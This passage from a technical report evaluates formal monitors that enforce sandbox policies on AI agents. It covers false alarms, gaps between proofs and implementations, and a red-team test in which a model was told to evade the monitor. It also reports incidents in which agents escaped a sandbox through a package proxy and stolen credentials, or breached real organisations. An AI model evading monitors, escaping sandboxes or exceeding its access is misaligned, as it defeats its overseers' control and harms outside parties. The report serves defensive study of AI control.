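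Only the 17 alarms about file contents, 1.1% of the benign runs, result from over-approximation. In the other 57, Tether correctly applied a policy stricter than the agent's way of working. Sistla and colleagues regard those denials as justified and suggest that Tether could ask a person instead. That would save the agent's work but bring back some of the reviewing the policy was meant to reduce.

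The false-alarm rate is probably somewhat optimistic, and may be higher on unfamiliar tasks, because the researchers had refined the policy on benchmark recordings. They don't report results on tasks they hadn't used for this.

Blocking even 4.7% of benign runs could be troublesome in daily use, because real attacks are rare. If ten of 10,000 runs were harmful, Tether would, at the measured rates, block all ten and about 465 benign runs, so about 98% of its blocks would be of benign runs. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue for more detailed models of what actions do.

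Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts whose behaviour the command line didn't reveal, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. Tether has an advantage here because it runs the script in isolation and observes what it does. But the comparison uses only runs that Tether can model, which excludes those that depend on content, where a language model has at least a chance of noticing a malicious edit. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with Tether's policy also wrongly blocked fewer benign runs than Tether did (23 against 69). The results support using the two together more than replacing one with the other.

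Tether would have blocked the same 344 runs even if Sistla and colleagues had never proved their seven invariants in Lean, because the monitor evaluates the same rules either way. The proofs matter for sequences that no benchmark contains. Researchers could measure the proofs' value by taking draft policies with known faults and comparing how many faults the proof attempts expose with how many the replays expose. Sistla and colleagues used both methods during development but don't report such a comparison.

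The replays do support the proofs' assumption that Tether translates real commands correctly into abstract actions. A serious translation error would probably have let some of the harmful runs through. This support is limited because a recorded agent, unlike a live one, can't react to a denial.

### Gaps between a proof and the running system

A correct proof can fail to protect a real system if its model of the system describes a tool incorrectly or omits a channel, if the enforcing software has a bug, or if the proven property isn't what the operator meant. Each of these problems has a partial remedy.

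#### Wrong assumptions about a tool

OpenShell's prover relies on a registry of what each program can do, and a wrong entry makes the proof wrong. Tether avoids much of this problem by recording a program's actual effects, regardless of its name, and over-approximating where the data went.

Tether still relies on some assumptions. To avoid flooding the monitor, it ignores certain routine reads that programs make when they start, and it groups unmodified system directories together. Someone had to judge these shortcuts harmless. Tether also records only what happens on the local machine. If the agent calls a remote service, Tether can follow the data sent and the reply received, but it can't observe what the service does in between.

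#### Channels outside the model

Tether blocks shared memory and some newer operating-system interfaces because programs can use them to exchange data without making the system calls that Tether records. Sistla and colleagues wrote additional rules that refuse background processes and databases altogether. The draft of OpenShell's prover likewise refuses features it doesn't model.

Refusal keeps the guarantee but can make the system much less useful. On LinuxArena, 71.5% of runs used background processes or databases without raising a question of content. If honest agents use these about as often, the stricter rules would stop most of their work. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate for those rules.

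Tether can currently decrypt web traffic only for the imitation services in its tests, so a real deployment would need an additional component to inspect encrypted traffic. Developers also can't refuse channels they don't know about.

#### Faults in the enforcing software

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether with random chains of file operations and also had an agent attack it. They told Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, to get past the monitor in a simple artificial environment. In five tasks, the agent's goal was to send out a protected file, and in five others it was to create, change or delete a file in a protected location. Each task had up to 15 rounds, and a round ended after 30 executed steps or 20 denials. They also used the same model to discard actions outside Tether's scope.

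The attacker succeeded in 40% of cases against the first version and in none against the third. The faults were in the software that records and translates commands. A proof about abstract actions couldn't have revealed them, because it covers only what happens after translation. This is the study's clearest measurement of how far an implementation can differ from a proven policy.

Sistla and colleagues argue that each successful attack on a formal monitor reveals a specific cause, which developers can fix for good. By contrast, a language-model reviewer given a new instruction may still fail on similar inputs. This is a fair point in favour of formal monitors, but testing ten tasks with one attacking model can't rule out other faults, which a more capable attacker might find.

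Developers could also prove that the enforcing code is correct, as Moon and Varshney did for a small agent framework. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a much larger project, a study by Tobias Philipp in which a supervised coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including cryptographic algorithms and protocols for secure connections. The agent wrote it in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with tools for proving that code meets stated conditions. The prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, with about 20 to 40 times less supervision than verification by hand would have needed, but the proofs did not catch several critical defects.

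The study supports using agents to write verified code, because it makes proofs much less work. It also shows that tens of thousands of successful checks don't rule out a critical mistake. A prover checks only the conditions it receives, so a proof can still succeed when the code has a defect that violates none of them.

#### A property that misses what the operator meant

When operators write a list of permitted hosts, most think about what data might leave. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that they should also consider what the agent could reach by taking control of a permitted service. An operator could prove that no confidential file leaves the sandbox and still overlook this risk, because the proof doesn't cover what the agent can gain access to.

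Witnesses help here because a concrete request often makes a misunderstanding obvious. Operators can also list some actions that the policy must allow and some that it must deny, then check the policy against both lists. The list of allowed actions also guards against empty proofs like the one Moon and Varshney found.

These checks find only the misunderstandings that somebody thinks to test for. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that organisations using NVIDIA's platform must write their own rules and permissions. A prover can compare those rules with a stated limit, but the people responsible still have to choose the limit.

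### Whether a query could have revealed the access

In several incidents in 2026, agents reached systems their developers hadn't intended them to reach. The public accounts don't report any policy query that the developers ran beforehand, so the judgements here about what a query would have found are inferences from the general descriptions of the incidents.

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

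In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an OpenAI model under evaluation had left its sandbox and entered Hugging Face's production systems. According to GitLab, which draws partly on a presentation by OpenAI, the sandbox had no direct internet connection but could reach a package proxy, a service that fetches software for machines inside a restricted network. The proxy was connected to the internet, and the agents gained control of it through flaws that were unknown at the time.

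A query over the sandbox's policy alone would probably have found nothing wrong. If the query had been whether an agent could connect to any host except the proxy, the solver would have returned "unsatisfiable". That proof would have been correct, but the agents would still have reached the internet.

A query about authority could have given a warning. It would assume that the proxy might use every permission it has, which is the conservative bound that Miller and Shapiro describe. The graph would then have one arrow from the sandbox to the proxy and another from the proxy to the internet, so a reachability search would find the path in two rounds. The search doesn't require knowing about the flaws, but it does require the proxy's own network permissions, which a sandbox policy normally doesn't contain.

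The same query would raise an alarm for every sandbox that uses a connected package proxy, including those where nothing goes wrong. But it would at least make the operator's choice explicit: load approved packages in advance and disconnect the proxy from the internet, or accept the path as a known risk and rely on the proxy's security.

A model of OpenAI's own network would have covered only part of the incident. According to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*, the agents also used stolen credentials on their way into Hugging Face's systems, and the model wouldn't show what those credentials permitted at another company.

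Digital Trends also reports that NVIDIA told Reuters its new platform could have prevented the breach. This is possible, but it would have depended on rules that someone had to write before anyone knew about the flaws. If those rules had allowed the requests the agents used, the supervisor would have passed them on. Digital Trends cites no test that reconstructs the incident with the platform in place.

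#### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An opinion piece in The Blaze, *Trump said the robot apocalypse is a 'hoax.'* (2026), attributes incidents of this kind to test environments that were mistakenly connected to the internet and agents that took real websites for simulated targets. The piece is openly partisan and isn't a substitute for a technical report, but its explanation is consistent with Anthropic's disclosure.

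If it is right, the operator could probably have found the access by checking whether the actual network configuration allowed any connection to an address outside the test network. This is a single-action question, and any reachable public address would be a witness. AWS already uses solvers to check networks. The operator would not need to predict what the model would do or know what it believes about its targets.

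The result depends on which configuration the tool reads. If it had read a design document that specified no internet access, it would have returned a proof that was valid for the design but didn't apply to the actual network. The proof could also fail to apply if the mistake was in a router or host setting that the tool's model of the network left out.

Before each evaluation, the operator could also run a simple live test by trying to contact a harmless outside address from inside the environment. If the connection succeeded, that would prove the environment isn't isolated, whatever the configuration appears to allow. A failure would show only that this one route was closed, while a query over the configuration can cover every address.

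#### OpenAI's agents and government websites

Republic World reported that in September OpenAI disclosed several cases from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US federal government websites. A query would probably have been less useful here, because if the agents had permission to search these sites, a list of reachable hosts would have contained nothing surprising.

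A containment query could still have shown whether the agents had more access than they needed. For example, if the operator's maximum allowed only reading, the solver could have returned a permitted request that submitted data to one of the sites. The query couldn't have shown which permitted searches would be inappropriate, because that depends on what the agent was looking for and why. Similarly, whether the code edit was malicious depends on what the agent wrote.

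Digital Trends reports that OpenAI then paused tool use by its most capable models while it worked to close gaps in its network restrictions. A query over the rules could have found those gaps only if they were in the rules. If a rule allowed too many hosts, the query would have returned a witness. If the rules were right but the filtering software failed to apply them, the query would have returned a proof, and only tests of the software could have exposed the fault.
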